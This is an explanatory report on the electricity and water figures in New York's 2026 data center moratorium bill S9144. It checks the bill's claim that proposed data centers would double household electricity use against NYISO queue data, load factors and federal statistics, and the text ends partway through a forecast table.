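# The energy and water demand figures in New York's data center moratorium bill, S9144

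## The bill, its numerical findings and the units they use

On 6 February 2026, two New York state senators introduced Senate Bill S9144, which would have stopped the state and its local governments from issuing permits for large data centers for at least three years. A data center is a site full of computers that store and process data for websites, cloud storage and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. The sponsors opened the bill with ten numbered reasons. In one, they wrote that data center electricity use in New York would grow by more than 9,000 megawatts, about double what all the state's households use. In another, they wrote that a tripling of data centers nationwide would take as much cooling water as 18.5 million households use.

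Neither the energy figure nor the water figure is safe to quote without qualification. The 9,000 megawatts is the total that developers have asked to connect to the grid, and many of their projects may never be built. The sponsors' own arithmetic gives an increase to about one and a half times, not the stated doubling. The water figure is for the whole United States, with no separate figure for New York, and it is based on a maximum rate of water use rather than a prediction of actual use.

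### What S9144 would have done

Senators Liz Krueger and Kristen Gonzalez sponsored S9144 (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the environmental conservation law*, 2026). Assemblymember Anna Kelles introduced a companion bill, A10141, three days after the Senate bill (New York State Assembly, *An Act to amend the environmental conservation law*, 2026).

S9144 applied to any data center "capable of using twenty megawatts of electricity or more". The test was the most a site could draw, so a 20-megawatt site running at half capacity would still have fallen under the pause. Buildings on adjoining land under common control counted as one data center, so a developer could not have avoided the pause by splitting a 60-megawatt campus into four 15-megawatt buildings.

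For sites of that size, no state agency, county or town could have issued a new permit for siting, construction or the start of operation. The ban would have lifted ninety days after two agencies finished their work. The Department of Environmental Conservation had to study the industry's effects and then write regulations, no sooner than three years after the law took effect. The Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's utilities, had to report on electricity and gas rates within eighteen months. It then had to issue orders making data centers pay the costs of serving them, again no sooner than three years after the law took effect. Neither the regulations nor the orders had a deadline, so "three-year moratorium" slightly understates the ban's length. The statement of purpose that appears in w.media's *New York lawmakers propose temporary moratorium on data centers* (2026)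 correctly gives a minimum of three years and ninety days. Permits already issued would have stayed valid. But a half-built data center that needed one more permit would have had to wait, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *New York proposes moratorium on data center permits* (2026).

Legislators later shortened the moratorium to one year and added it to a broader bill, which both houses passed, according to Kelles's August newsletter to constituents (New York State Assembly, 2026). The bill was still waiting for Governor Kathy Hochul on 2 September, according to *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* (Hughes, 2026). Seven weeks earlier, she had signed the executive order described in ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026).

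### Findings 2, 3 and 8

A legislative finding is a statement of fact at the start of a bill that gives reasons for it and has no legal force of its own. The threshold, the ban and the studies in S9144 would have worked the same way without its ten findings. But the findings are the sponsors' public case for the pause, and three of them rely on a comparison with households.

Only finding 3 concerns New York. In it the sponsors wrote that data center electricity use in the state "has been projected to increase by more than 9,000 MW", and that this is "approximately double the electricity use of all New York households combined". They named neither the forecaster nor the year. Megawatts measure how fast a site uses electricity, while a household's "electricity use" usually means the amount of electricity on its bill. Comparing the two requires a conversion, which the sponsors did not show.

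Finding 2, which is national, starts from a "projected tripling of data centers across the nation in the next five years", after which data centers would be "consuming more electricity than 28 million households". It is unclear whether "tripling" refers to the number of buildings, their capacity or their electricity use. These can grow at different rates because a new site can be many times the size of an old one. The grammar suggests that the 28 million households figure covers all data centers after the tripling, not just the increase, but this isn't explicit.

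Finding 8 is also national. The sponsors wrote that, after a nationwide tripling, data centers would need as much water as 18.5 million households use, "just for cooling the servers". The finding includes no date or time period. Because finding 3 is about New York, someone skimming the list could easily mistake this for a state figure. Amendola and Lombardi (2026), in *Proposed data centers in New York would use significant energy*, a fact-check for PolitiFact, reported that Krueger's office uses a count of 7.8 million households for the state. If finding 8 were about New York, the state's data centers would use more than twice as much water as all its households combined.

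The sponsors cited no source for any of the three, though they credited "a Bloomberg analysis" in finding 7, on electricity prices. w.media reprinted the bill's purpose paragraph, which appears to open the sponsors' memorandum, the explanatory note that New York legislators file with a bill. The paragraph describes the pause and the studies but gives no figure for power or water. The sponsors' statements in the launch announcement, *NY Legislators Introduce Strongest Data Center Moratorium Bill in the Country* (2026), give none either. The announcement came from Food & Water Watch, the environmental group that organized the campaign for a moratorium.

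In a March op-ed, Krueger and Kelles repeated the claim of a doubling, but with 9.5 gigawatts in place of "more than 9,000 MW". Krueger's office explained the electricity figure in May, in response to a question from Amendola and Lombardi. The office pointed to a spreadsheet of 35 proposed projects and put the state's household use at 6.24 gigawatts, which makes 9.5 gigawatts about 1.5 times household use, not double. The water figure of 18.5 million households also appears in an April fact sheet, Food & Water Watch's *New York's Data Center Crisis* (2026), as the equivalent of "as many as" 720 billion gallons a year across the country. The fact sheet gives this as an upper limit, whereas Finding 8 uses the words "would require", with no such qualification.

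### Power, energy and load factor

A megawatt (MW) is a unit of power, the rate at which something uses electricity, and 1,000 MW make a gigawatt (GW). A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a unit of energy, the amount used over time. It equals a billion kilowatt-hours, the unit used on household electricity bills. A year has 8,760 hours, so a constant demand of 1 GW uses 8.76 TWh in a year.

Very few electricity users run at full power all the time, so converting peak load to annual energy use requires a load factor. The load factor is a user's average load over a year divided by its peak load, the highest power it draws at any time. A data center with a peak load of 100 MW and a load factor of 80 percent has an average load of 80 MW. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, it uses 700,800 megawatt-hours, or 0.70 TWh. At a load factor of 50 percent, the same data center with the same grid connection would use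 0.44 TWh.

People also calculate the load factor against the capacity a developer has requested, which may be more than the site ever draws. If a developer requests 100 MW but the site peaks at 80 MW and averages 64 MW, the load factor is 80 percent against the peak and 64 percent against the request. Applying the 80 percent figure to the requested 100 MW would overstate the energy by a quarter.

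Estimates often don't state the load factor they assume. In a fact sheet, Food & Water Watch estimates that a 500 MW data center proposed by the company Stream in Genesee County, in western New York, would pay $754 million a year for electricity at the local residential price of 17.22 cents per kilowatt-hour. That sum implies annual use of 4.38 TWh, so the group has assumed a load factor of 100 percent, with the data center running at full power every hour of the year. A load factor of 80 percent would lower the estimate to about $603 million, but it wouldn't change the group's broader point that the project would pay far less than households do for each unit of power.

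Whether peak demand or total energy use is the better measure depends on the concern. Engineers have to build power plants and lines for the peak, because a shortfall on even one hot evening causes blackouts. Fuel burned, emissions and most of a household's bill depend on total energy use. Kenneth Gillingham, an energy economist at Yale, told Amendola and Lombardi that peak consumption often matters more than the total because of the stress it can put on the grid. He also pointed out that the bill's sponsors compared peak demand for data centers, 9.5 GW, with average demand for households, 6.24 GW. Household demand varies widely over a day and a year, from heavy air conditioning use in August to almost nothing at four in the morning, so its peak is well above its average. The comparison therefore overstates the data centers' share, even if all of them get built.

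### Requests and forecasts

The New York Independent System Operator (NYISO) is the nonprofit that runs the state's high-voltage grid and forecasts its demand. A large load is a project, such as a data center or chip factory, that is big enough to need its own study before it connects to the grid. NYISO keeps a list of requests to connect these projects, called the interconnection queue. The spreadsheet that Krueger's office relied on is a list of this kind. Amendola and Lombardi found that some of the projects on it have cleared their regulatory and construction hurdles and others have not.

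Filing a request costs much less than building a data center. Developers drop projects, build them late or smaller than planned, or draw less power than they reserved. They can also file for more than one site while they decide where to build. The total can therefore change quickly. The sponsors cited 9.5 GW in early March, a version of the spreadsheet that NYISO released several weeks later showed 11 GW, and by August Kelles's Assembly newsletter put the total at more than 12 GW. That growth came from paperwork rather than new construction.

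A load forecast, by contrast, estimates how much demand will be on the system in a given year. To get from the queue to a forecast, NYISO has to judge which projects will go ahead, when, and at what fraction of the power they requested. Finding 3 uses the wording of a forecast, "has been projected to increase", for a sum of requests. Later in the bill, S9144 separates the two. The topics it requires the Department of Environmental Conservation to study include "active proposals for new data centers" and, as a separate item, projections of future growth. It also lets the department allow for uncertainty in those projections.

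### Water: withdrawal, consumption and WUE

Water withdrawal is the water that a user takes from a source such as a river, an aquifer or a city main. Water consumption is the part that the user does not return, mostly because it evaporates. A data center that takes in 100 million gallons over a year and returns 30 million through a sewer or an outfall has withdrawn 100 million and consumed 70 million. Withdrawal matters to a town with limited pump and pipe capacity, and consumption matters to people downstream. The study list in S9144 also separates the two, with one line for water that data centers discharge and another for water "lost to evaporation", but finding 8 refers only to "water usage", which could mean either withdrawal or consumption.

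A second distinction is between direct water use at the data center, mainly for cooling, and indirect use at the power plants that generate its electricity. Food & Water Watch estimates that indirect use makes up 71 percent of data centers' water footprint, and calls the cooling water "just a drop in the bucket" by comparison. That somewhat overstates the difference, since 71 percent is about two and a half times the remaining 29. The phrase "just for cooling the servers" does limit finding 8 to direct use, so the sponsors left out the larger share of the water.

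To estimate direct water use, researchers usually start from electricity. Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the number of liters used on site per kilowatt-hour of the computing equipment's electricity, which excludes power for fans, pumps and lights. Despite the name, a lower figure is better. If 0.60 TWh of the 100 MW data center's 0.70 TWh a year reaches the computers, the site uses 600 million liters, or about 159 million gallons, at a WUE of 1 liter per kilowatt-hour. At a WUE of 2 it uses twice that, with the same building size and workload, so it matters a great deal whether an estimate uses a typical rate or the highest one.

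All three findings end with a household equivalent, which is a quantity divided by what one household is assumed to use. This makes big numbers easier to picture, but it hides two assumptions, one about the quantity and one about the household. Food & Water Watch equates the 500 MW project in Genesee County with more than 600,000 New York households, or roughly 0.8 kilowatts each. This compares a household's average load with a data center running at full power. At 80 percent power, the equivalent falls to about 480,000 households. For water, the weak assumption is household use. The group's figure of 18.5 million counts only what American homes use indoors, so including lawn watering would lower the number of homes.

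## The 9,000 megawatts of new demand

The "more than 9,000 MW" in finding 3 almost certainly comes from NYISO's interconnection queue, but the evidence is indirect. Krueger's office has explained the source of a later version of the number, the 9.5 gigawatts in the March op-ed, but that explanation doesn't cover the number in the bill.

### Two routes to the queue

Amendola and Lombardi checked the op-ed's figure against the NYISO spreadsheet of 35 projects that Krueger's office cited, so its source is documented. But the op-ed ran on 5 March, four weeks after the bill was introduced, and the sponsors could have taken the earlier number from a different source.

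The most likely published source for the bill's figure of "more than 9,000 MW" is a news story that E&E News ran on 24 December, six weeks before the bill. *New York data center surge presents economic development conundrum* (French, 2025) reported that large new users were seeking more than 12,000 MW in New York, more than three-quarters of it for potential AI data centers. Three-quarters of 12,000 is 9,000. The link is an inference from this arithmetic and the date. The sponsors' staff could just as well have added up the projects in NYISO's spreadsheet and rounded down.

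Both routes lead to the same queue. A monthly report to the New York State Reliability Council (NYSRC), which sets reliability rules for the state's grid, reprints it project by project. The list dated 20 December 2025, in NYSRC's January report (2026), has 46 requests totaling 12,577 MW. Judging by their names, 35 of them are for data centers. Those total 10,235 MW, or 81 percent, which fits French's description.

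The next list, dated 20 January 2026 and reprinted in NYSRC's February report (2026), was the last before the bill. It has 48 requests totaling 11,946 MW. Removing 13 that appear to be for chip plants, industrial parks and other users leaves 35 requests and 9,469 MW, which matches the count and total that Krueger's office gave. The match is strong evidence that the office used this list or one very close to it, but not proof, because sorting projects by name involves some guesswork.

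### How a project joins the queue

*Large Load FERC Show Cause Order*, a July 2026 presentation by two NYISO managers, describes the current rules (Gilbraith and Stuart, 2026). A new user has to apply to NYISO if it wants more than 10 MW from a line of 115 kilovolts or above, the voltages that carry power in bulk. On lower-voltage lines the threshold is 80 MW. Smaller requests go through the local utility's own procedure. A 60 MW data center on a 69-kilovolt line would therefore have fallen under S9144 without having to enter NYISO's queue, so the queue can exclude some of the data centers the bill would have covered.

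After a project applies, it undergoes a system impact study to check whether the new load would harm the reliability of the high-voltage network. The result is informational and doesn't oblige anyone to pay for upgrades. The study also doesn't assess whether the state would have enough power plants if all the other requests went ahead too. Once NYISO's Operating Committee approves the study, the developer can choose to continue with the utility that owns the lines. The two carry out a more detailed facilities study and then sign an interconnection agreement. NYISO is not a party to that agreement, and its part of the process doesn't commit the developer to build.

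The best guide to what developers pay is what federal regulators think is missing from NYISO's rules. On 18 June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission, ordered NYISO to justify its rules for large loads or change them. According to Gilbraith and Stuart, FERC advised adding nonrefundable application fees and clear obligations to pay for studies. It also wanted developers to meet stricter readiness requirements as a study went on, to deter speculative and duplicate requests. Developers might also have to disclose similar requests pending for the same customer.

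A queue can lose many of its projects when developers have to decide whether to continue. In a separate queue for power plants and batteries, 88 projects totaling 12,400 MW dropped out in a single month as NYISO's study moved from its first phase to its second, leaving 92, according to NYSRC's January report. Power plants and data centers are different businesses, so that dropout rate is not a sound estimate for the 9,000 MW.

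NYISO has proposed a new process for loads of 50 MW or more. Under it, NYISO would spend 90 days screening each project, partly to check whether the state has enough generation to serve it, and another 90 days on the impact study. The final agreement would still be between the developer and the utility. NYISO asked FERC to pause its case while NYISO worked on the changes. According to FERC (2026), NYISO argued that it has long had its own load rules, which differ from FERC's standard ones. All the requests behind the bill's figure were made under the existing rules.

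### The market monitor's critique

Potomac Economics, the consulting firm that acts as NYISO's independent market monitor, criticized the process in its *2025 State of the Market Report*. NYISO studies large loads but has very little control over whether they connect. State and local authorities have that control through permits and utility regulation, but there is no formal process for warning them when new loads would make the grid unreliable. The danger is greatest when projects are built faster than the power plants needed to serve them. The monitor thinks developers could keep building even when the price of generating capacity has risen to levels that signal a shortage.

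Not knowing which projects will go ahead also makes planning expensive. If NYISO leaves uncertain projects out of its studies and developers build them anyway, the state could run short of power. If it includes speculative ones, as it would by treating all 9,000 MW as a projection, ratepayers may end up paying to keep old plants open or build new ones for data centers that never open.

The monitor also found a gap in the treatment of flexible users. A cryptocurrency mine can pass its impact study by saying that it will cut its power use at peak times, and could later switch, without a new study, to a business that can't. Most of the large users in the queue have indicated that they won't cut their power use at peak times or build generation on site.

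The monitor mainly recommends that NYISO calculate and publish how much inflexible load each part of the grid can take, instead of arranging supply in advance for projects that may not be built. It also wants agreements to distinguish users that will accept power cuts from those that won't. Users that accept cuts would connect faster and more cheaply, but would need another study before switching to service without them.

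NYISO can't make all of these changes alone, because utilities, the state, and local governments control much of the process. NYISO (2025) told FERC that uncertainty over federal jurisdiction was complicating reform. Six days after the sponsors introduced S9144, the New York Public Service Commission (2026) issued an order on the state's side of the process. The Commission counted 11.9 GW of large loads in the queue and said more than 8.3 GW had entered in 2025.

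### How fast the queue grew

In 2022 the queue held six large loads with a combined 1,045 MW, according to NYISO. By July 2025 it held 29, with nearly 6,055 MW, and the combined load then doubled in five months. Two requests from St. Lawrence County, dated 2 September 2025, account for 2,795 MW of that growth.

The total has kept rising in 2026, though not every month. NYSRC's April report (2026) includes the list for the end of February, and the market monitor also put the total at over 12 GW in March. By May, 51 projects totaled 12,670 MW, according to the Regional Plan Association's *Reviewing NYISO’s Power Trends Report*. The list for 31 May, in NYSRC's July report (2026), has 53 projects totaling 13,949 MW. The last column of the table below counts the requests that appear, from their names, to be for data centers.

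| Date of list | All large loads | Total MW | Apparent data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 6 | 1,045 | – |
| July 2025 | 29 | about 6,055 | – |
| 20 December 2025 | 46 | 12,577 | 35 (10,235 MW) |
| 20 January 2026 | 48 | 11,946 | 35 (9,469 MW) |
| 28 February 2026 | 48 | 12,244 | 35 (9,813 MW) |
| 31 May 2026 | 53 | 13,949 | 38 (10,842 MW) |

The January list probably shows the queue at the end of 2025, since JD Supra's *NYISO Considers Revisions to Large Load Interconnection Process* gives the same count of 48 for 31 December. The May figure for data centers would be about 11.2 GW if it included a 350 MW request called Patriot Forge Tap, whose purpose isn't clear from its name. One of the data centers added since February, the 400 MW Highwall Data Center, is listed in Clearfield County, which is in Pennsylvania, where a New York utility owns a transmission line.

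Between December and January, the total for the apparent data centers fell by 766 MW without any project joining or leaving. The drop came from three requests in St. Lawrence County, named Arsenal Data Site 250, 500 and 1000, which share a filing date and a power line. Their sizes changed from 250, 500 and 1,000 MW in December (1,750 MW in total) to 233, 233 and 467 MW in January (933 MW in total).

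The January sizes look like three phases of one campus, which would grow to 233 MW, then 466 MW, then 933 MW. If so, the December sizes were probably running totals for a slightly larger version of the same campus, and adding them together would have counted the first phase three times.

Other requests changed in size without any sign of double counting. North East Data, a project in Niagara County, was listed at 150 MW in December, 56 MW in January and 500 MW in February. Developers can make changes this large long before building anything.

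### What makes up the 9,500 megawatts

The 13 requests left out of the January total add up to 2,477 MW. The two largest, at 480 and 576 MW, are for two phases of the chip factory that Micron plans in Onondaga County, near Syracuse. Two more, at 300 MW each, are for STAMP, an industrial park in Genesee County. The rest include a technology park in Broome County, a power allocation at Alcoa's site in Massena and a state health laboratory.

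Some of these could still turn out to be data centers. Stream has proposed its 500 MW data center in Genesee County, so at least part of the STAMP request may be for computing. Counting all 600 MW of it would bring the total to about 10.1 GW. On the other hand, the two biggest requests from St. Lawrence County may not be data centers, since their names, St. Lawrence Infrastructure 1 and 2, don't mention data. Krueger's office must have counted them or something of similar size, because the other 33 add up to only 6,674 MW.

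The 35 requests are very uneven in size. The five largest make up half the total:

- St. Lawrence Infrastructure 2, at 1,935 MW
- 1 Gig Data Center in East Fishkill, Dutchess County, at 1,000 MW
- St. Lawrence Infrastructure 1, at 860 MW
- an additional request for the redevelopment of the Remington factory in Herkimer County, at 500 MW
- the largest of the three Arsenal requests, at 467 MW

The nine smallest requests, each under 100 MW, add up to only 436 MW. The smallest is for 22 MW, so all 35 exceed the bill's 20 MW threshold. Whether demand reaches the bill's figure depends far more on a few very large proposals than on the other thirty.

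Half of the requested power is in one county:

| Area | Requests | MW |
|---|---|---|
| St. Lawrence County | 10 | 4,774 |
| Niagara and Erie counties | 9 | 1,546 |
| Dutchess and Westchester counties | 2 | 1,200 |
| Onondaga, Cayuga, Tompkins and Yates counties | 6 | 860 |
| Herkimer and Albany counties | 3 | 780 |
| Suffolk County | 1 | 177 |
| Rockland and Orange counties | 4 | 132 |

None of the listed projects is in New York City. *Data center developers descend on upstate New York* (French, 2025) reported that developers have been looking for closed coal plants, old factory sites and relatively cheap power, and the list fits that. Several projects would connect at the former coal plants at Kintigh and Milliken. In Westchester County, a 200 MW request gives the address of the closed Indian Point nuclear plant. These sites already have heavy transmission lines, which developers would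 otherwise have to wait for.

The projects are also at different stages, and developers' start dates vary widely. Eight of the 35 requests, totaling 5,075 MW, weren't due to start until 2028 or later, and the largest wasn't due to start until July 2030. Three others had start dates that had already passed, and one had no date.

Those dates often change. In January, the start date for Greenidge Load, a project in Yates County, was June 2025; a month later, it was April 2030. The North Country Data Center in St. Lawrence County was due to start in December 2024. By May 2026, its start date had moved to July 2026 and its size had grown from 176 to 435 MW.

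### "Projected to increase"

Finding 3 presents this sum of requests as a projection, but the 9,469 MW has no target year because it combines projects due to start in 2024 with others due in 2030. NYISO tracks the projects' progress, but according to the market monitor, it has no way to predict how many developers will build in the long term. The sponsors could accurately have written that developers had asked to connect more than 9,000 MW of data centers.

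NYISO's projections are much lower than 9,000 MW. In November 2026, it expected data centers to add about 1,700 MW of new demand by 2036, according to Fingerlakes1.com's *When data centers use power could shape New York’s grid shortfall* (2026).

According to the market monitor, the large loads that entered service in New York in the past decade total even less, about 500 MW. Most of that was cryptocurrency mining. The data centers on the January list would add 19 times that total.

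That ratio can't be used to predict what share of the projects will fail, because about four-fifths of the power on the January list came from requests filed in 2025, and a project that applied last year for a 2029 start isn't late. Developers may also be more determined now than when most large loads were small mining operations. The near-term start dates are a fairer test of the list. Nine of the 35 requests, totaling 1,522 MW, had start dates in 2026. To meet those dates, developers would have had to connect about three times as much load in one year as all large loads had in the previous ten.

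## The comparison with all New York households

Even if developers built every data center counted in the 9,000 MW, finding 3's claim that they would use twice as much electricity as all New York households would still be wrong.

### The office's calculation

For the op-ed's version of the claim, Krueger's office started with 576 kilowatt-hours, its figure for an average New York household's monthly electricity use. It divided that by 744, the number of hours in a 31-day month, to get 0.774 kilowatts, and rounded up to 0.8. It then multiplied that by 7.8 million households to get 6.24 GW, Amendola and Lombardi reported.

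The op-ed's 9.5 GW is 1.52 times 6.24 GW. The bill's 9,000 MW is 1.44 times 6.24 GW, slightly further from double than the op-ed's figure.

The method is reasonable, and its shortcuts matter very little. Using the average month of 730 hours instead of 744, and skipping the rounding, gives 6.15 GW. The rounding weakened the sponsors' comparison, because a higher household total makes the data centers look smaller. NYISO's *2026 Gold Book Forecast Graphs* (2026) supports the household count, giving the same 7.8 million for 2025.

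For 9,000 MW to be double household use, New York's 7.8 million households would have to draw a combined average of 4,500 MW, or about 420 kilowatt-hours a month each. No state has an average that low, according to the federal Energy Information Administration's table *2024 Average Monthly Bill*. The lowest was Hawaii's, at 495 kilowatt-hours.

The doubling may have come from a mix-up of units. At 576 kilowatt-hours a month each, 7.8 million households use 4,493 gigawatt-hours a month. Dividing 9,000 MW by 4,493, without first converting the monthly energy into power, gives almost exactly two. This is a guess, and the match could be a coincidence.

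### Federal sales data

Household electricity use is a little lower in federal data than in the figure from Krueger's office. According to EIA, New York's 7,420,214 residential customers used an average of 571 kilowatt-hours a month in 2024. That comes to 50.8 TWh over the year, or an average load of 5.8 GW.

New York's total household electricity use changes slowly. EIA's *2023 Average Monthly Bill* lists 7,384,444 residential customers using an average of 566 kilowatt-hours a month, or 50.2 TWh for the year, about 1 percent less than in 2024. EIA released state sales data for 2025 in October 2026, but household use would have had to fall by more than a fifth in one year to reach 4.5 GW.

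Most of the gap between 5.8 and 6.24 GW comes from the number of households. EIA counts customer accounts, and households in an apartment building with one shared meter may not have their own accounts. If the utility bills the building as a business, their electricity doesn't appear in the residential total. So 5.8 GW is probably a slight undercount. If all 7.8 million households used the 2024 average, the total would be 6.1 GW.

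With either total, 9,000 MW is about 1.5 times average household load, and 9.5 GW is about 1.6 times.

### Peak against peak

Those ratios still compare a peak with an average, the mismatch Gillingham objected to. He suggested avoiding it by estimating the household peak as well.

He cited data showing that homes usually account for just over a third of electricity demand. He applied that share to New York's summer peak of roughly 30 GW, which gives a household peak of about 10 or 11 GW. The op-ed's 9.5 GW is slightly less than that estimate, and the 11 GW in the later version of the spreadsheet is about the same.

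Both of his inputs are close to published figures. EIA's *New York Electricity Profile 2024* (2025) puts 2024 sales to all New York customers at 140.5 TWh, so homes took 36 percent. The summer peak in NYISO's 2026 forecast is 32,024 MW, a little higher than his round number, according to *2027-2028 IRM PBC* (Sealander, 2026), a presentation on the state's reserve requirements. Taking 36 percent of that peak gives a household peak of about 11.6 GW. The bill's 9,000 MW would be a little under four-fifths of the household peak.

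The weak point in Gillingham's estimate is the assumption that households account for the same share of demand in the peak hour as over the whole year. Their share could well be higher on a hot evening, when people come home and turn on the air conditioning as offices close. The household peak would then be above 11.6 GW, and data center demand would be smaller relative to it. Measuring household demand in the peak hour would settle this, but the estimate is good enough to rule out data center demand being twice the household peak. For 9,000 MW to be twice that peak, homes would have to account for only 14 percent of the state's summer peak.

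Data centers may well be running close to full power in that hour. Food & Water Watch wrote in its April fact sheet that AI data centers plan to keep running when demand peaks, whereas cryptocurrency mines respond to electricity prices.

### Energy over a year

The bill's phrase "electricity use" suggests a comparison of energy rather than power. The table applies three load factors to the figures in the bill and the op-ed and compares the results with the 50.8 TWh that New York's residential customers used in 2024.

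| Load factor | Energy from 9,000 MW | Multiple of household use | Energy from 9,500 MW | Multiple of household use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 78.8 TWh | 1.55 | 83.2 TWh | 1.64 |
| 80 percent | 63.1 TWh | 1.24 | 66.6 TWh | 1.31 |
| 70 percent | 55.2 TWh | 1.09 | 58.3 TWh | 1.15 |

Data centers with a combined 9,000 MW could not use twice as much electricity as all New York households, because they would have to run at 129 percent of full power all year. Even with every site at full power every hour, the requests would have to total about 11.6 GW. The total of more than 12 GW that Kelles gave in August would exceed that, but at a load factor of 80 percent, the requests would have to total 14.5 GW.

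The data centers that requested the 9,000 MW would use as much energy as all New York households if they drew an average of just under 65 percent of that power.

### What load factors data centers reach

Published measurements of data center load factors are scarce, and many of the figures in use are planning assumptions. *Forecasting for Large Loads* (Wilson and Meyer 2025), a report for the nonprofit Energy Systems Integration Group, reviewed more than two dozen forecasts by utilities and grid operators. MISO, which runs the grid across much of the Midwest, has used 75 percent for every kind of large load. Dominion Energy, the main utility in Virginia, has proposed a separate class for customers above 25 MW with a load factor of 75 percent. Arizona Public Service has a class for customers with load factors of at least 92 percent. The Virginia and Arizona figures are conditions for joining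 a customer class, so they don't show the load factor of a typical data center.

ISO New England's *ISO-NE establishes forecast framework for data centers, other 'large loads'* (2026) puts large loads at around 110 megawatts of peak demand in the 2030s and about 800 gigawatt-hours a year in the first half of that decade. These figures imply an intermediate load factor of about 83 percent.

The best evidence from operating sites comes from Texas, where the grid operator has compared the hourly demand of different types of data center. Cryptocurrency mines cut their use steeply when wholesale prices are high. Data centers for cloud computing and for companies' own systems run more steadily, so they have higher load factors. But Wilson and Meyer think these patterns are unlikely to hold for newer gigawatt-scale sites, for which utilities have no comparable history. Forecasters often put little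 trust in the load factors customers supply, even in signed contracts.

Load factors of 70 to 80 percent are therefore reasonable for a rough estimate. Some sites may well run above 90 percent, but an average of 100 percent across 35 data centers isn't realistic because it would leave no room for maintenance or variation in the computers' workload.

Even the lower rows of the table may be too high, because they use the requested power as the peak. A company that rents data center space to several tenants may not know what equipment they will install, so it requests the most power they could need. The California Energy Commission assumes, based on one utility's records, that a finished data center will peak at 67 percent of its requested capacity. Exelon, a large utility company, uses an average of 70 percent, even for projects whose developers have made financial and construction commitments.

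If the California ratio held in New York and every project were built, 9,000 MW of requests would lead to a peak of about 6,000 MW. At a load factor of 80 percent against that peak, the data centers would use 42 TWh a year, about five-sixths of what the state's households use. One utility's records are weak evidence for a group of projects as large and varied as New York's, but the result shows how easily the estimate can fall from double household use to less than household use.

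New data centers also take years to reach full load. Dominion has found that cloud providers' sites take three to five years, and sites with several tenants take five to seven. So the multiples in the table apply to a year well after the last project opens.

### PolitiFact's rating

PolitiFact rated the claim of a doubling "Mostly False" in May 2026. That claim came from the March op-ed in the Albany *Times Union*, not from S9144. But Finding 3 has almost the same wording with a smaller number, so the objection to the doubling applies to it slightly more strongly.

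Amendola and Lombardi explained the rating by writing that the statement had an element of truth but left out critical facts. They relied on the office's own division and the mismatch between peak and average. They accepted the 9.5 GW as what the projects would need "when and if all of the proposed projects are operational", so the rating doesn't account for how many of the projects developers will build.

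The fact-check did not dispute that the added demand would be large. Gillingham called 9.5 GW "enormous" and said the grid was "woefully unprepared" for an increase of that size. The state totals support him, since an extra 9.5 GW would be about 30 percent of the forecast summer peak. At a load factor of 80 percent, it would add 66.6 TWh a year, almost half of what utilities and other suppliers sold to all New York customers in 2024. According to EIA, New York's power plants generated 129 TWh that year, already less than customers bought.

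### The defensible version

Food & Water Watch had the ratio right by April 2026. It wrote in a fact sheet urging legislators to pass S9144 that data centers were seeking more than 9,000 MW, "about 1.5 times" what every household in the state consumed in 2024. It based the household figure on EIA data it had consulted in February, the month the sponsors introduced the bill. It cited French's December story in E&E News for the 9,000 MW, which makes it somewhat more likely that the bill's number also came from that story.

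The group also wrote that the data centers were "seeking" this power, which is accurate for a list of requests. But its figure of 1.5 still compares the data centers' full power with households' average use, so it matches the top row of the table.

*Will Governor Hochul Hit the Pause Button on Data Centers*, a commentary from the New York Public Interest Research Group (NYPIRG), gives a similar ratio for a larger total. It cites state regulators as the source for more than 11,000 MW of proposed data centers, or around 1.5 times the demand of all households. Using EIA's household total, 11,000 MW at full power would be 1.9 times household use. A ratio of 1.5 implies a load factor of about 79 percent, so the regulators may have allowed for data centers running below full power.

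Using the bill's own number, the sponsors could have written that the proposed data centers, if all were built, would use up to about 1.5 times as much electricity in a year as all New York households. The "up to" is needed because 1.5 assumes the data centers always run at full power. With a load factor of 70 to 80 percent, the multiple is between 1.1 and 1.2, and it could fall below 1 if the sites never draw all the power their developers requested. Gillingham's comparison of peak demand is more useful for readers worried about blackouts rather than total consumption, and it puts the data centers' peak somewhat below that of households.

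## What New York's grid operator forecasts

According to Fingerlakes1.com's November report, NYISO expects 1,700 MW of new demand from data centers, less than a fifth of the 9,000 MW in finding 3. In July 2026 it was planning for about 2,700 MW of new large loads of every kind by 2036. Even so, its preliminary results show the state running short of power plants from 2033, partly because of the new loads.

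### How requests become a forecast

Every spring NYISO publishes its forecasts in a report known as the Gold Book. The latest one cited here, *2025 Load & Capacity Data Report* (2025), describes the method. Forecasters first model ordinary demand from population, employment, incomes and the electricity used by lights, appliances and heating systems. They then subtract the expected effects of efficiency programs and rooftop solar panels, and add demand from electric vehicles, newly electrified buildings and large loads. NYISO adds large loads as individual projects, so the forecast depends heavily on which projects it includes.

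The baseline forecast, which NYISO considers the most likely outcome, includes "certain large load projects" from the queue and some projects outside it. Some of those outside the queue are presumably small enough to apply to their local utility instead.

According to NYISO's *Power Trends 2026* (2026), planners judge case by case whether a project is mature enough to include in the forecast, how quickly its demand will grow, and how much its owner is able and willing to cut use when the grid is under strain. They may have to make these judgments before the project's interconnection studies are complete. On 1 May 2026, 33 of the 51 projects in the queue had not finished NYISO's impact study. Another 14 had an approved impact study but had gone no further. Three were waiting for or undergoing the utility's facilities study, and one was under construction.

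PJM, which runs the grid in a region from New Jersey to Illinois, has more explicit rules (PJM 2026). It assumes that a data center takes at least 36 months to reach full demand after opening, and then uses 70 percent of its final capacity unless there is support for another figure. It also labels projects firm or non-firm and checks its data center total against national projections.

Applying PJM's 70 percent rule to the 12,670 MW in New York's queue on 1 May would leave about 8,900 MW. NYISO expects at most about 2,880 MW of that queue to be on the system by 2040, roughly a third of the 8,900 MW. So most of NYISO's reduction probably comes from leaving projects out, and much less from assuming that the remaining ones will draw less than they requested.

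### The 2025 forecast, year by year

The 2025 Gold Book, published ten months before the bill, has the most detailed figures. The table gives its baseline forecast, which combines data centers with other large loads and includes sites already running in 2025.

| Year | Large loads at summer peak (MW) | Large load energy (TWh) | Statewide summer peak (MW) | Statewide energy (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
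| 2025 | 466 | 3.7 | 31,471 | 152.4 |
| 2026 | 1,023 | 7.8 | 31,990 | 155.5 |
| 2027 | 1,329 | 10.1 | 32,280 | 157.2 |
| 2028 | 1,500 | 11.3 | 32,410 | 158.7 |
| 2029 | 1,718 | 12.9 | 32,620 | 160.4 |
| 2030 | 2,005 | 15.1 | 32,910 | 163.2 |
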